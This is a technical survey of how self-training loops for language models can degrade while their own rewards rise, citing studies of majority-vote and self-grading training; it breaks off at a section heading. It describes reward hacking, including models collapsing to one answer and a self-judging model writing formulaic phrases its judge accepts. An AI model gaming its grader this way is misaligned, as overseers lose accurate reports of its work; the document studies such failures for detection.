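# Detecting silent degradation in self-training loops without ground-truth labels

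## How a self-training loop can get worse while its own metrics improve

A self-training loop trains a machine-learning model, today usually a large language model, on answers, labels or rewards that come from the model's own outputs. Developers use these loops where correct answers are scarce, because experts cost money and there may be no expert who knows the answers to the hardest problems. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines such systems as ones that run without continuing human annotation and build each pass on the products of the last. The model helps to acquire the data, select it and learn from it, and an automated evaluation monitors the whole process. Because the evaluation is automated too, an error that the model makes consistently can pass through every stage.

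A *round* is one pass of the loop, and a *checkpoint* is the model saved at a given point. A *ground-truth label* is a reference answer or a judgement of correctness from outside the loop, such as from an answer key. A *pseudo-label* is a substitute, an answer that the loop treats as correct because the model produced or preferred it. *Internal metrics* are numbers the loop computes from its own outputs, such as reward, agreement and confidence. *Silent degradation* is a fall in correctness, or in the range of problems the model can solve, while the internal metrics hold steady or rise.

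### One round, step by step

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) introduced Self-Rewarded Training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* It is about as simple as a self-training loop gets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mid-sized mathematics model, on problems without using the answer key. Their standard round works as follows.

1. Draw 16 problems.
2. Sample 32 solutions to each from the current model.
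3. Read off the final answer of each solution and take the most common one as the pseudo-label. Solutions without a readable answer get no vote, and a problem with no readable answers drops out.
4. Give a solution reward 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. Update the model once, so that solutions with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.

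The next round takes its votes from the updated model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers differs only in step 3, where an answer key supplies the label. A developer would see the same reward curves from either method.

### Three rewards without an answer key

The majority-vote reward for a solution $y$, given $n$ sampled solutions $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to the same problem, is

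$$r(y)=\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{ans}(y)=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=a]\Big].$$

The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The average reward over the $n$ solutions is the *vote share*, the fraction of solutions that give the most common answer. A rising reward curve by itself therefore means only that the solutions agree more.

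A loop can also reward the model's own certainty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collects five rewards built from these probabilities. Some multiply or average the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose; others measure how concentrated the probabilities were at each step. A product of probabilities shrinks with every extra token, so it favours short answers whatever their content, while an average over tokens rises when the model pads its answer with predictable repetition.

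The third common reward uses the model as a judge that reads an answer and returns a grade or a preference. This works for essays and advice, which have no final number to count. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) groups judge scores, likelihood and confidence as self-reward, meaning any score that comes from the model alone, without using the true answer.

### Eight samples, five of them wrong

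Suppose a model answers one problem eight times. Five solutions end in 12 and three end in 15, and the right answer is 15. The vote share is 5/8, or 0.625, and the accuracy is 3/8, or 0.375. The majority-vote reward gives 1 to each wrong solution and 0 to each right one. The usual update subtracts the average reward, so it makes each wrong solution more likely, with a weight of +0.375, and each right one less likely, with a weight of −0.625.

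He and colleagues worked out where repeated pushes of this kind lead. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty that holds the updated model near the previous one. If the update ran all the way to its optimum with the pseudo-label fixed, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}.$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ each round. With $\beta=1$, chosen only for easy arithmetic, the vote share in the example rises from 0.625 to about 0.82, 0.92 and 0.97 over three rounds, while accuracy falls from 0.375 to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03. In the limit, the vote share is 1 and accuracy is 0. Real training moves more slowly because it takes only a partial step towards each optimum. The convergence proof also assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises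 its probability, which He and colleagues checked empirically.

With few samples the majority can change. If the model's underlying probabilities really are 0.625 and 0.375, a fresh draw of eight gives the right answer the majority about 14% of the time and ends in a tie about 21% of the time. So a single round can go the right way by luck. What about the average direction? *Co-RL* (2026) contains a proof for the case of two competing answers and an odd number $K$ of samples. With $p$ now the probability of the *right* answer and $\eta$ the speed of learning,

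$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,p(1-p)\,G_K(p),$$

where $G_K(p)$ is a weighted balance of right votes against wrong ones and has the same sign as $p-\tfrac12$. Below one half, accuracy falls; above it, accuracy rises. One half itself is an equilibrium, but an unstable one, like a ball on top of a hill.

Most problems have more than two candidate answers, so whether the right answer wins the vote depends partly on how the other votes are split. It can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered, or lose with 45% if a single wrong answer gets more. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models the general case as a race between the leading answers, in which the winner is locked in early in training.

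### When the same push helps

If the five agreeing solutions in the example were right instead, the same updates would raise accuracy from 0.625 to 1. Self-training loops improve accuracy this way often enough that people use them.

Self-training can improve a model even though learning only from its own outputs gives it no new information about the world. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can hold knowledge it has trouble using. Finding the single most likely answer can be computationally very hard, while scoring a given answer takes little computation. Training on the model's own scores concentrates its output on the responses to which the starting model assigned the highest self-reward, which they call *sharpening*. In their tests across seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 responses and keeping the most likely one often beat ordinary decoding. For one small model on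 a set of mathematics problems, correct solutions had visibly higher likelihood than incorrect ones.

For sharpening to work, the model's confidence must start out aligned with correctness. Otherwise, training amplifies wrong answers. The starting model must also give good answers enough probability for sampling to find them. Huang and colleagues call this condition coverage and show that deliberate exploration can relax it.

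He et al. studied the mechanism by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, for 100 passes each, with a certainty reward. On 22 problems, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. The top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The experiment and the model are small, but the results fit the theory closely.

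In a companion experiment, training on problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong still flipped two other problems from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved when trained on directly, so the model's confidence already favored correct answers on them. Even so, the result shows that the share of wrong pseudo-labels in a round does not directly determine how much the round damages the model.

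In a whole training set, the leading answer is right on some problems and wrong on others. Suppose there are 100 problems, each with two competing answers, and the leading answer always has a vote share of 0.625. If the leading answer is right on 60 of them, average accuracy starts at 0.525, and complete sharpening raises it to 0.60. If it is right on only 40, accuracy falls from 0.475 to 0.40. The vote share rises from 0.625 to 1 in both cases. Even in the first case, the model can no longer solve 40 problems that it used to solve some of the time.

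Sharpening of this kind stops at the accuracy of the initial majority vote. A loop can fall far below that, because all problems share one set of weights and there is an easier way to maximize the reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every prompt earns the maximum reward on all of them. If this behavior is easier to learn than mathematics, continued training can lead to it, as happened in some of their longer runs.

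### The quantities that describe a checkpoint

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, usually estimated by averaging over many samples. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right, so it also captures correct answers that the model produces only occasionally.

*Entropy* measures spread. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, it is $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ bits, which is zero when one outcome is certain. *Token entropy* applies this formula to the next-token distribution and averages over the text. *Answer entropy* applies it to the final answers and ignores how the model derived them. In the idealised limit that He and colleagues derive, answer entropy reaches zero, but all solutions ending in the winning answer keep their relative probabilities, so the wording can still vary and token entropy can stay above zero.

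*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution, $P$, has moved from another, $Q$, and is defined as $D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log_2(P_i/Q_i)$. Training code commonly computes it per token between the current model and the starting one, and penalises it. The penalty can be very light. Shafayat and colleagues, for example, used a coefficient of 0.001.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its observed rate of correctness. If vote share is used as the confidence, a calibrated model is right on about 62.5% of the problems where its vote share is 0.625. On the collection above where the leading answer is correct on 60 problems, the model starts close to calibrated. After training, its confidence is 1, but only 60% of its answers are correct.

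For the eight samples, these quantities change as follows over the course of training. The KL divergence here compares the distributions of final answers.

| Quantity | The five agreeing samples are wrong | The five agreeing samples are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote share (average reward) | 0.625 → 1 | 0.625 → 1 |
| Answer entropy, bits | 0.95 → 0 | 0.95 → 0 |
| KL divergence from the start, bits | 0 → 0.68 | 0 → 0.68 |
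| Pass@1 | 0.375 → 0 | 0.625 → 1 |
| Pass@8, on these samples | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

### Two worlds that look the same

The upper three rows of the table are identical in both columns, and adding rows of the same kind would not help tell them apart. A *label-free signal* is any measurement that needs no ground-truth labels. It may use the prompts, the model's answers, its probabilities, its weights, and even the answers of other models. Two worlds could share all of these and differ only in which answers are true. Every label-free signal would then have the same value in both worlds, even though the model's accuracy differs. So no threshold on such a signal, and no combination of such signals, can separate improvement from degradation unless some assumption rules out one of the worlds.

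In arithmetic the second world is impossible, because 15 either is or isn't the right answer, and a program that can check the arithmetic makes use of this. But such a check counts as a ground-truth label here, because its result does not come from the loop. The argument applies to cases where no such check exists.

In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) note that estimating accuracy from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions, because the relation between inputs and labels could be anything. Their example is a classifier trained to tell images of 0 from images of 1. If the meanings of "0" and "1" are swapped at test time, every prediction is wrong, but the unlabelled images can't reveal this because they are the same as before.

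Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, for a setting with labelled data from a source distribution and only inputs from a target distribution. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target can be identified if and only if the available information determines the target's true relation between inputs and labels. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose that two different relations, $P$ and $P'$, both fit the data. A classifier that predicts 0 wherever $P$ makes label 1 more likely than $P'$ does, and 1 wherever $P$ makes it less likely, has strictly higher error under $P$ than under $P'$, even though the observable data are the same. Identifying an arbitrary model's accuracy is therefore as hard as identifying the best possible predictor.

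Collecting more unlabelled data does not solve this problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about a related problem, in which extra unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution but do not reduce uncertainty about the correct labels. In a self-training loop, a million more unlabelled prompts can likewise make the vote share more precise without making it more informative about correctness.

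### Assumptions that rule out one of the worlds

The most common solution is to assume that part of the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. Under *label shift*, the frequency of each label changes but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. Either assumption lets one reweight errors on the labelled source data to obtain the error on the target data. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the same data fit both assumptions but the two give different error rates, so choosing between them requires information beyond the data.

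The paper's practical method relies on a fixed link between confidence and correctness. It finds the confidence threshold at which the share of labelled source examples above the threshold equals the model's accuracy on those examples. It then uses the share of new examples above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy on the new data. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but the model stayed fixed while the data changed. In a self-training loop the model changes, and a reward for certainty pushes both right and wrong answers over the old threshold, so the estimate would climb towards 100% whether the model was improving or getting worse.

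Steinhardt and Liang assume instead that three sources of evidence are independent once the true label is known, which helps estimate accuracy from agreement. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors, and each has accuracy $a$ whether the true answer is yes or no. Any two of them agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$. If every pair agrees 68% of the time, then $a$ is 0.8 or 0.2, and it must be 0.8 if we assume the models beat chance. Three models are also enough to solve for the accuracies when they differ, but two are not. Eight samples from one model don't meet the independence assumption, because they come from the same weights and tend to share the same misconceptions.

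*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) applies a version of the two-worlds argument to language models whose supervisor sees only text. Suppose someone asks what a certain Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. The study exists in one world but not in the other, and if checking is impractical, a fluent answer looks the same in both. Mason and Anand propose using token entropy to tell the two cases apart. On 200 questions put to four small models, it separated good answers from fabrications with a score of 0.757, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For citations, though, the relation reversed, and the invented ones had lower entropy. The method assumes that entropy stays correlated with correctness after training, and Mason and Anand leave open whether fine-tuning could break that correlation. A loop that rewards low entropy trains directly on this signal, so it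 seems unwise to rely on the correlation there.

Disagreement between experts gives some information about their accuracy, even with no assumptions about their errors. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes that two experts who disagree cannot both be entirely right, while complete agreement rules out no possible evaluation of them. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), he uses this logic to build alarms for panels of judging models. When an alarm goes off, at least one judge has certainly missed the required standard. Agreement offers no such certainty, and confident unanimous error occurs in practice. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two families of leading models on financial questions and found cases where a model gave the same wrong answer to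 every variant of a question.

Applied to the eight samples, this logic makes vote share an upper bound on accuracy. If a problem has one correct answer and the samples split five to three, at least three must be wrong, so their accuracy is at most 0.625. If all eight agree, they could all be right or all be wrong. Majority-vote training raises the upper bound to 1 on every problem, whether or not the majority answer is correct, by removing the disagreement that would have been evidence of error.

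## Training runs in which the reward rose and accuracy fell

Researchers can tell improvement from degradation by training on problems with known answers and hiding those answers from the loop. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with language models. In four of them, accuracy in some runs rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. The fifth explains why a loop can learn even from wrong pseudo-labels.

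### Majority voting on competition problems

Shafayat and colleagues ran their majority-vote loop on three sets of problems. The largest and hardest, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, mostly from a website for mathematics competition training. The other two have 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark and 919 from past rounds of AIME, an American school contest. The researchers tested the checkpoints on recent contest problems that were not in the training data, averaging over 32 samples per problem.

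On all three training sets, the best checkpoint was about twice as accurate as the starting model. On MATH and AIME, that checkpoint matched a model trained the same way with the true answers. On DAPO, accuracy at first climbed as fast as it did with true answers, peaked around steps 400 to 600, and then collapsed. At 16 problems per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, well before the end of the first pass through the data.

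When accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. By step 1,200 the model output 1 as the answer to every problem. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The correct answer is eight, but the model output the word "espionage", a dash and the final answer 1. The text before the answer was close to random, so token entropy was high even though every answer was the same. The jumps in reward and KL divergence are easy to see on a chart, but in this run they happened as accuracy fell, so they gave little or no advance warning.

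The collapse depended on the training data. On MATH, it appeared only after more than two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, stayed stable on MATH, had mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that collapse comes sooner on harder problems. To test this, they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, and the model completed three passes without collapsing. Selecting the easy problems by vote share, which needs no answer key, worked about as well as selecting them by true accuracy.

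In the run on easy problems, the reward rose quickly to about 0.9 and stayed there. A developer who stopped every run with a reward close to 1 would also stop good runs.

Training on fixed labels also prevented the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues took the majority votes once, from the starting model, and trained on those stored labels. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was similar to that of the ordinary loop. This probably worked because the stored labels stay the same as the model changes. A model that answered 1 to every problem would lose its reward on almost all of them, whereas in the ordinary loop the majority answer would also become 1 and the model would keep its reward.

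### Different rewards fail differently

He et al. trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO problems with five rewards. One was majority voting, and the other four measured the model's certainty. Early on, the model trained with majority voting matched or beat one trained on true answers. Later, the majority answer's share of the votes kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell.

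Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Sampling more solutions per problem made the model collapse sooner, even though it should make the vote more reliable. With 32 samples the model collapsed within 180 steps and with 16 within 220, while with eight or fewer it lasted the whole pass through the data. Splitting each batch into many small updates was far worse, and in the extreme case the model collapsed within 20 steps. The rewards came from the model as it was at the start of the batch, and the model had changed by the later updates. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. With the most stable settings combined, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

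The rewards led to different kinds of bad output:

- Under majority voting and *self-certainty*, which rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform, the model got worse slowly. Neither reward caused a collapse within one pass.
- When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the answers became too short.
- Under the two entropy-based rewards, the model filled its answers with repeated text.

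A developer can catch the last two by tracking answer length and reading a few of the answers. Slow degradation under majority voting is harder to catch because the answers still look normal.

He and colleagues conclude that the rise and fall is universal and that settings change only its timing. Their results with self-certainty as the reward support this less clearly, because the model remained stable at every number of samples they tried, though it also improved very little.

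Surprisingly, the model was more likely to collapse, with its reward rising while its accuracy fell, when it was trained on more problems. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

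The researchers think that a model trained on a handful of problems memorises those answers and leaves its general behaviour mostly unchanged. The KL divergence fits this explanation, since it reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But a factor of two is a small margin for separating a stable run from a collapsing one, and a developer with a single run would not know from its KL divergence which kind it was.

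Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. They explain that once all samples for a problem agree, every solution gets the same reward, so the problem no longer changes the weights. On a large dataset, the model keeps encountering new problems on which its samples disagree, so training continues to push it towards agreement.

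### What the model collapse step requires

He et al. propose a measure called the *model collapse step*, the training step at which a model's "reward accuracy" falls below 1% under majority voting. Among the seven models they tested, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. Measuring the collapse step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed between steps 14 and 195.

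They describe the measure as needing no ground-truth labels, but their own formula contradicts this. Reward accuracy is the share of sampled solutions for which the majority-vote reward equals the reward that the answer key would give:

$$\text{reward accuracy}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{vote}}(y_{i,j})=r_{\text{true}}(y_{i,j})\big],$$

where $M$ is the number of problems and $N$ the number of solutions per problem. Nobody can compute $r_{\text{true}}$ without the reference answers. The model trains without labels, but the person measuring the collapse needs them. So the method saves computation and not labels.

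The measure would also come too late as an alarm. If the majority answer to a problem is right, the two rewards agree on every solution to it, so reward accuracy can drop below 1% only when the majority is wrong on more than 99% of the problems. The collapse step is useful for comparing candidate models on a labelled dataset before a project starts. A vote share of 1 would not be a reliable alarm during a real loop either, because the stable run on 32 problems also reached it.

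### Which models and subjects hold up

Whether and when a run failed depended heavily on the starting model. In He and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta, failed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by about step 200. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained on worked reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. Having more parameters did not help Qwen3-4B-Base, which collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

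*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to science questions and puzzles about graphs, using 1,024 training problems per run. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra mathematical training, which improved in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as its outputs converged on a single answer.

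Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting one group tested, but it was among the slowest rewards to degrade in He and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different models and amounts of data, so both results can be right, but they make it hard to call any of these rewards safe in general.

Even these results may slightly overstate how well the method works. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between one and 15 times out of 16, which requires an answer key. In a loop with no labels, the training set would also contain problems that the model never gets right.

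Rahman and colleagues also found that a fast-rising reward can be a bad sign. They trained models on only eight problems, with rewards based on true answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on a mathematics benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. They had another language model check the reasoning, and in mathematics many of Llama's correct answers did not follow from the steps before them. They conclude that Llama was largely memorising.

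A model's training before the loop can change the outcome. Majority voting improved the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after it had been trained further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with verified, fully written-out reasoning. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. So results with one model are weak evidence that a loop will be safe with another, even if the data and the reward stay the same.

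### A model that grades its own answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used the model as its own judge. After the model solved a problem, they prompted it again with the solution and asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes".

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across six trials, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a model trained on true answers. But when they continued training far past this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write formulaic solutions that the judge accepted, with many repetitions of the final answer and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

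Using a separate judge did not prevent the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments. They found little difference between a judge that changes with the model and a frozen copy of the starting model. With two other frozen models as judges, accuracy also peaked and then declined. Averaging the scores of four judges, three of them frozen models from other families, smoothed the reward curve, but the collapse still occurred because the model found phrasings that most of the judges scored highly.

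Putting the correct answer into the judge's prompt for a small random share of the problems helped far more. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when the judge had answers for 10% of the problems, and declined slightly when it had them for 1%.

Surprisingly, 1% is nearly enough. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help, although they did not test this. Suppose the judge can't see the true answer, and persuasive phrasing raises its probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99. The logarithm rises by only 0.04. If the judge can see the true answer, a wrong solution might get 0.01 and a right one 0.99, a difference of 4.6 in the logarithm. The update subtracts the average reward but does not rescale the result, so one problem with a known answer would change the weights about as much as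 a hundred problems without one.

These results come from a single dataset of fairly easy problems, and 1% may help less where the judge has trouble using the answer it is shown.

Self-grading was more reliable on a task where checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues used Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The judge's agreement with the truth dipped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while true accuracy kept rising. The small base model still needed the right grading instructions, and only one of the two prompts they tried worked.

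### Wrong votes can still train a better model

Single-problem runs by He and colleagues showed that wrong pseudo-labels on one problem need not harm the model on others. They found the same when they trained on 32 problems for which the starting model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, every pseudo-label was wrong and the vote share was approaching 1, yet the model improved on two sets of contest problems that it had not trained on.

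Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, most models did about as well as with clean labels. The Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even with 70% replaced. Llama got worse in both subjects when 50% or more were replaced, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles. In mathematics, Llama's reward curve looked almost the same regardless of how many labels were wrong.

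Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training sums the gradients from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to the shared weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest comes from the other problems. A wrong label therefore does lasting harm only if its gradient moves the weights in the same direction as the gradients from other wrong labels.

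To check this, they computed the update twice from the same sampled solutions, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true rewards. They compared the two updates by their cosine, which is 1 when both point the same way. Two updates computed with true rewards on different problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because each problem adds noise. After they corrected for this noise, the cosine between the majority-vote and true-reward updates was 1 within the margin of error on all five models. In the first batch of one run, the majority was wrong on 76 problems. By a first-order estimate, the update from the whole batch still made right answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

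The theory behind this compares the misdirected part of the update with the update from true answers. The ratio of their sizes, $R$, satisfies

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels and $B$ is the number of problems in the batch. For a single problem, $s_e$ is the typical size of the error and $s_g$ is the typical size of the correct push. Alignment between problems is $\rho_e$ for the errors and $\rho_g$ for the correct pushes.

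For example, suppose half the labels are wrong, $s_e=s_g$, and $\rho_g=0.02$, which is close to what Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors share no direction ($\rho_e=0$), a batch of 256 problems gives $R\approx0.29$. The cosine is then 0.96, provided the wrong labels don't also weaken the correct part, and larger batches bring it closer to 1. If the errors share a direction, with $\rho_e=0.04$, then $R\approx0.71$ and the cosine is 0.82. A larger batch no longer helps, because the errors add up as fast as the correct part does.

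At the start of training, the errors from majority voting were no more aligned than those from a random reward. Wilson and colleagues also flipped up to 30% of the true labels at random, which did not change the direction of the update. When they instead flipped the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost that direction.

This may not fully reassure someone running a loop, because the comparison leaves out problems on which all sampled answers were right or all were wrong, since true rewards give no update there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 problems. Majority voting also gives no update when all the answers are right, but when they are all wrong and differ, it still pushes the model towards one of the wrong answers. These are the hardest problems, and Shafayat and colleagues saw the collapse on hard data.

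The two findings are compatible, because majority voting can give good updates early in a run and later reinforce one bad habit across all problems. The main comparison of errors during training covers the starting model and steps 10 and 20. Over a whole run, the model trained on true answers still ended ahead. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where many problems share a misconception, or where the loop returns to the same problems until the errors build up. A habit of answering 1 to everything is an error shared across all problems.

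Finding that 40% of the pseudo-labels are wrong doesn't prove that the model is getting worse. Proving that also requires measuring the model's own accuracy, preferably on problems outside the training set.

### Four types of failure

Which signal to watch depends on how the loop fails. The table lists four types of failure, which can overlap in a single run. Loss of rare skills is supported more by the theory of sharpening than by these experiments, which mostly plotted average accuracy.

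| Failure type | What the model does | What the loop's own metrics do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed answer for all prompts | Gives the same final answer to every problem | Reward and KL divergence jump suddenly | Shafayat and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO |
| Confident error specific to each prompt | Repeats one wrong answer per problem, with different answers to different problems | Vote share climbs towards 1, as it does when the answers are right | He and colleagues: 32 problems with wrong majorities |
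| Loss of rare skills | No longer finds right answers that it used to find occasionally | Vote share rises; pass@1 may rise too while pass@k falls, but both need an answer key | Complete sharpening on problems where the leading answer is wrong |
| Exploited judge | Writes text that scores well without solving the problem | The judge's score keeps rising | Rentschler and Roberts: Qwen3-4B-Base grading itself on GSM8K |

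## Entropy and diversity of the model's outputs

Most of the failures described so far make a model's outputs less varied. Measuring variety takes little extra compute, because a self-training loop already samples many solutions to each prompt. But successful training also makes outputs less varied. How much a developer can infer from a fall in diversity depends on what the measure counts, and on whether it compares outputs within one prompt, across prompts or across rounds.

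### Five measures of diversity

The first section covers the first two measures, token entropy and answer entropy. For outputs without a final answer, such as essays, researchers can group texts that mean the same thing and compute the entropy over the groups, called *semantic entropy*. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats semantic entropy as separate from token entropy and uses semantic entropy to order training questions from easy to hard.

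Two other measures compare wording. *Distinct-n* is the number of different $n$-word sequences in a set of texts, divided by the total number of such sequences. *Self-BLEU* is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. It is the average BLEU score of the sampled texts, each scored with the other samples as references. A high value means the samples repeat each other, so charts often show 1 minus self-BLEU, which rises with diversity.

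Diversity of wording can rise while answer entropy falls. Suppose a model writes "so x is 12" and "so x is 15". The two texts contain six two-word sequences, of which four are different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. If the model instead writes "so x is 12" and "therefore we get 12", all six are different and distinct-2 is 1, even though both texts give the same answer.

The fifth measure, the *pass@k gap*, is pass@k minus pass@1, or how much a model gains from repeated attempts. Computing it requires an answer key. If a model gives the same answer to a prompt every time, the gap on that prompt is zero. Zero answer entropy therefore shows, without labels, that the gap has closed, but not whether pass@1 rose or pass@k fell.

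### Why training lowers entropy

A language model computes a score for each possible token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, traced the fall in entropy to how training changes these scores. For a small change $\Delta z_a$ in the logit of each option $a$, with current probabilities $\pi(a)$, entropy changes by

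$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big).$$

The covariance is positive when the options that gain score were already likely. Reinforcement learning raises scores according to the *advantage*, the reward minus the average reward, so entropy falls when likely options get above-average rewards. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

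The eight samples from the first section illustrate this if we treat each final answer as one option. The majority answer is more likely and has a positive advantage. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is about 0.12, so answer entropy falls. If we instead used an answer key that marked the minority answer correct, the covariance would be −0.12, and entropy would rise until the two answers were equally likely, then fall.

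Majority voting almost never produces such a rise, because by definition it rewards the most common answer. Apart from sampling noise, the covariance at the level of final answers can't be negative. Training with an answer key can therefore temporarily raise answer entropy while the model learns a rare right answer, whereas training with majority voting lowers it from the start.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated how each token's update affects entropy in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. Rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token was already more probable than is typical at that point in the text, and raises it if the token was less probable. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. They added up these effects while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems with true answers. The entropy-lowering updates outweighed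 the others, and average token entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps.

Shafayat and colleagues saw their fixed-answer collapse with the same model and problems, and the collapsed model's text had high token entropy. An alarm for low token entropy would therefore have stopped a run with true rewards and missed the collapsed model.

In ordinary training with true answers, accuracy often rises as entropy falls. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation

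$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy on the test problems, $H$ is average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the set-up. Accuracy approaches its ceiling of $b-a$ as entropy approaches zero. Some of the fall may still be avoidable. They proposed limiting the updates to tokens with a high covariance, and according to verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of a training library, this improved average accuracy over the standard method by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

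*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the correlation between entropy and performance varied greatly from task to task, and concluded that entropy is not a reliable proxy for performance. It also found that models with a stronger entropy collapse were more poorly calibrated. Rising entropy doesn't guarantee varied outputs either. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runs with too much entropy in which, by steps 80 to 200, the wording had converged on rigid templates built around words such as "so" and "let".

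### Majority voting and the loss of rare right answers

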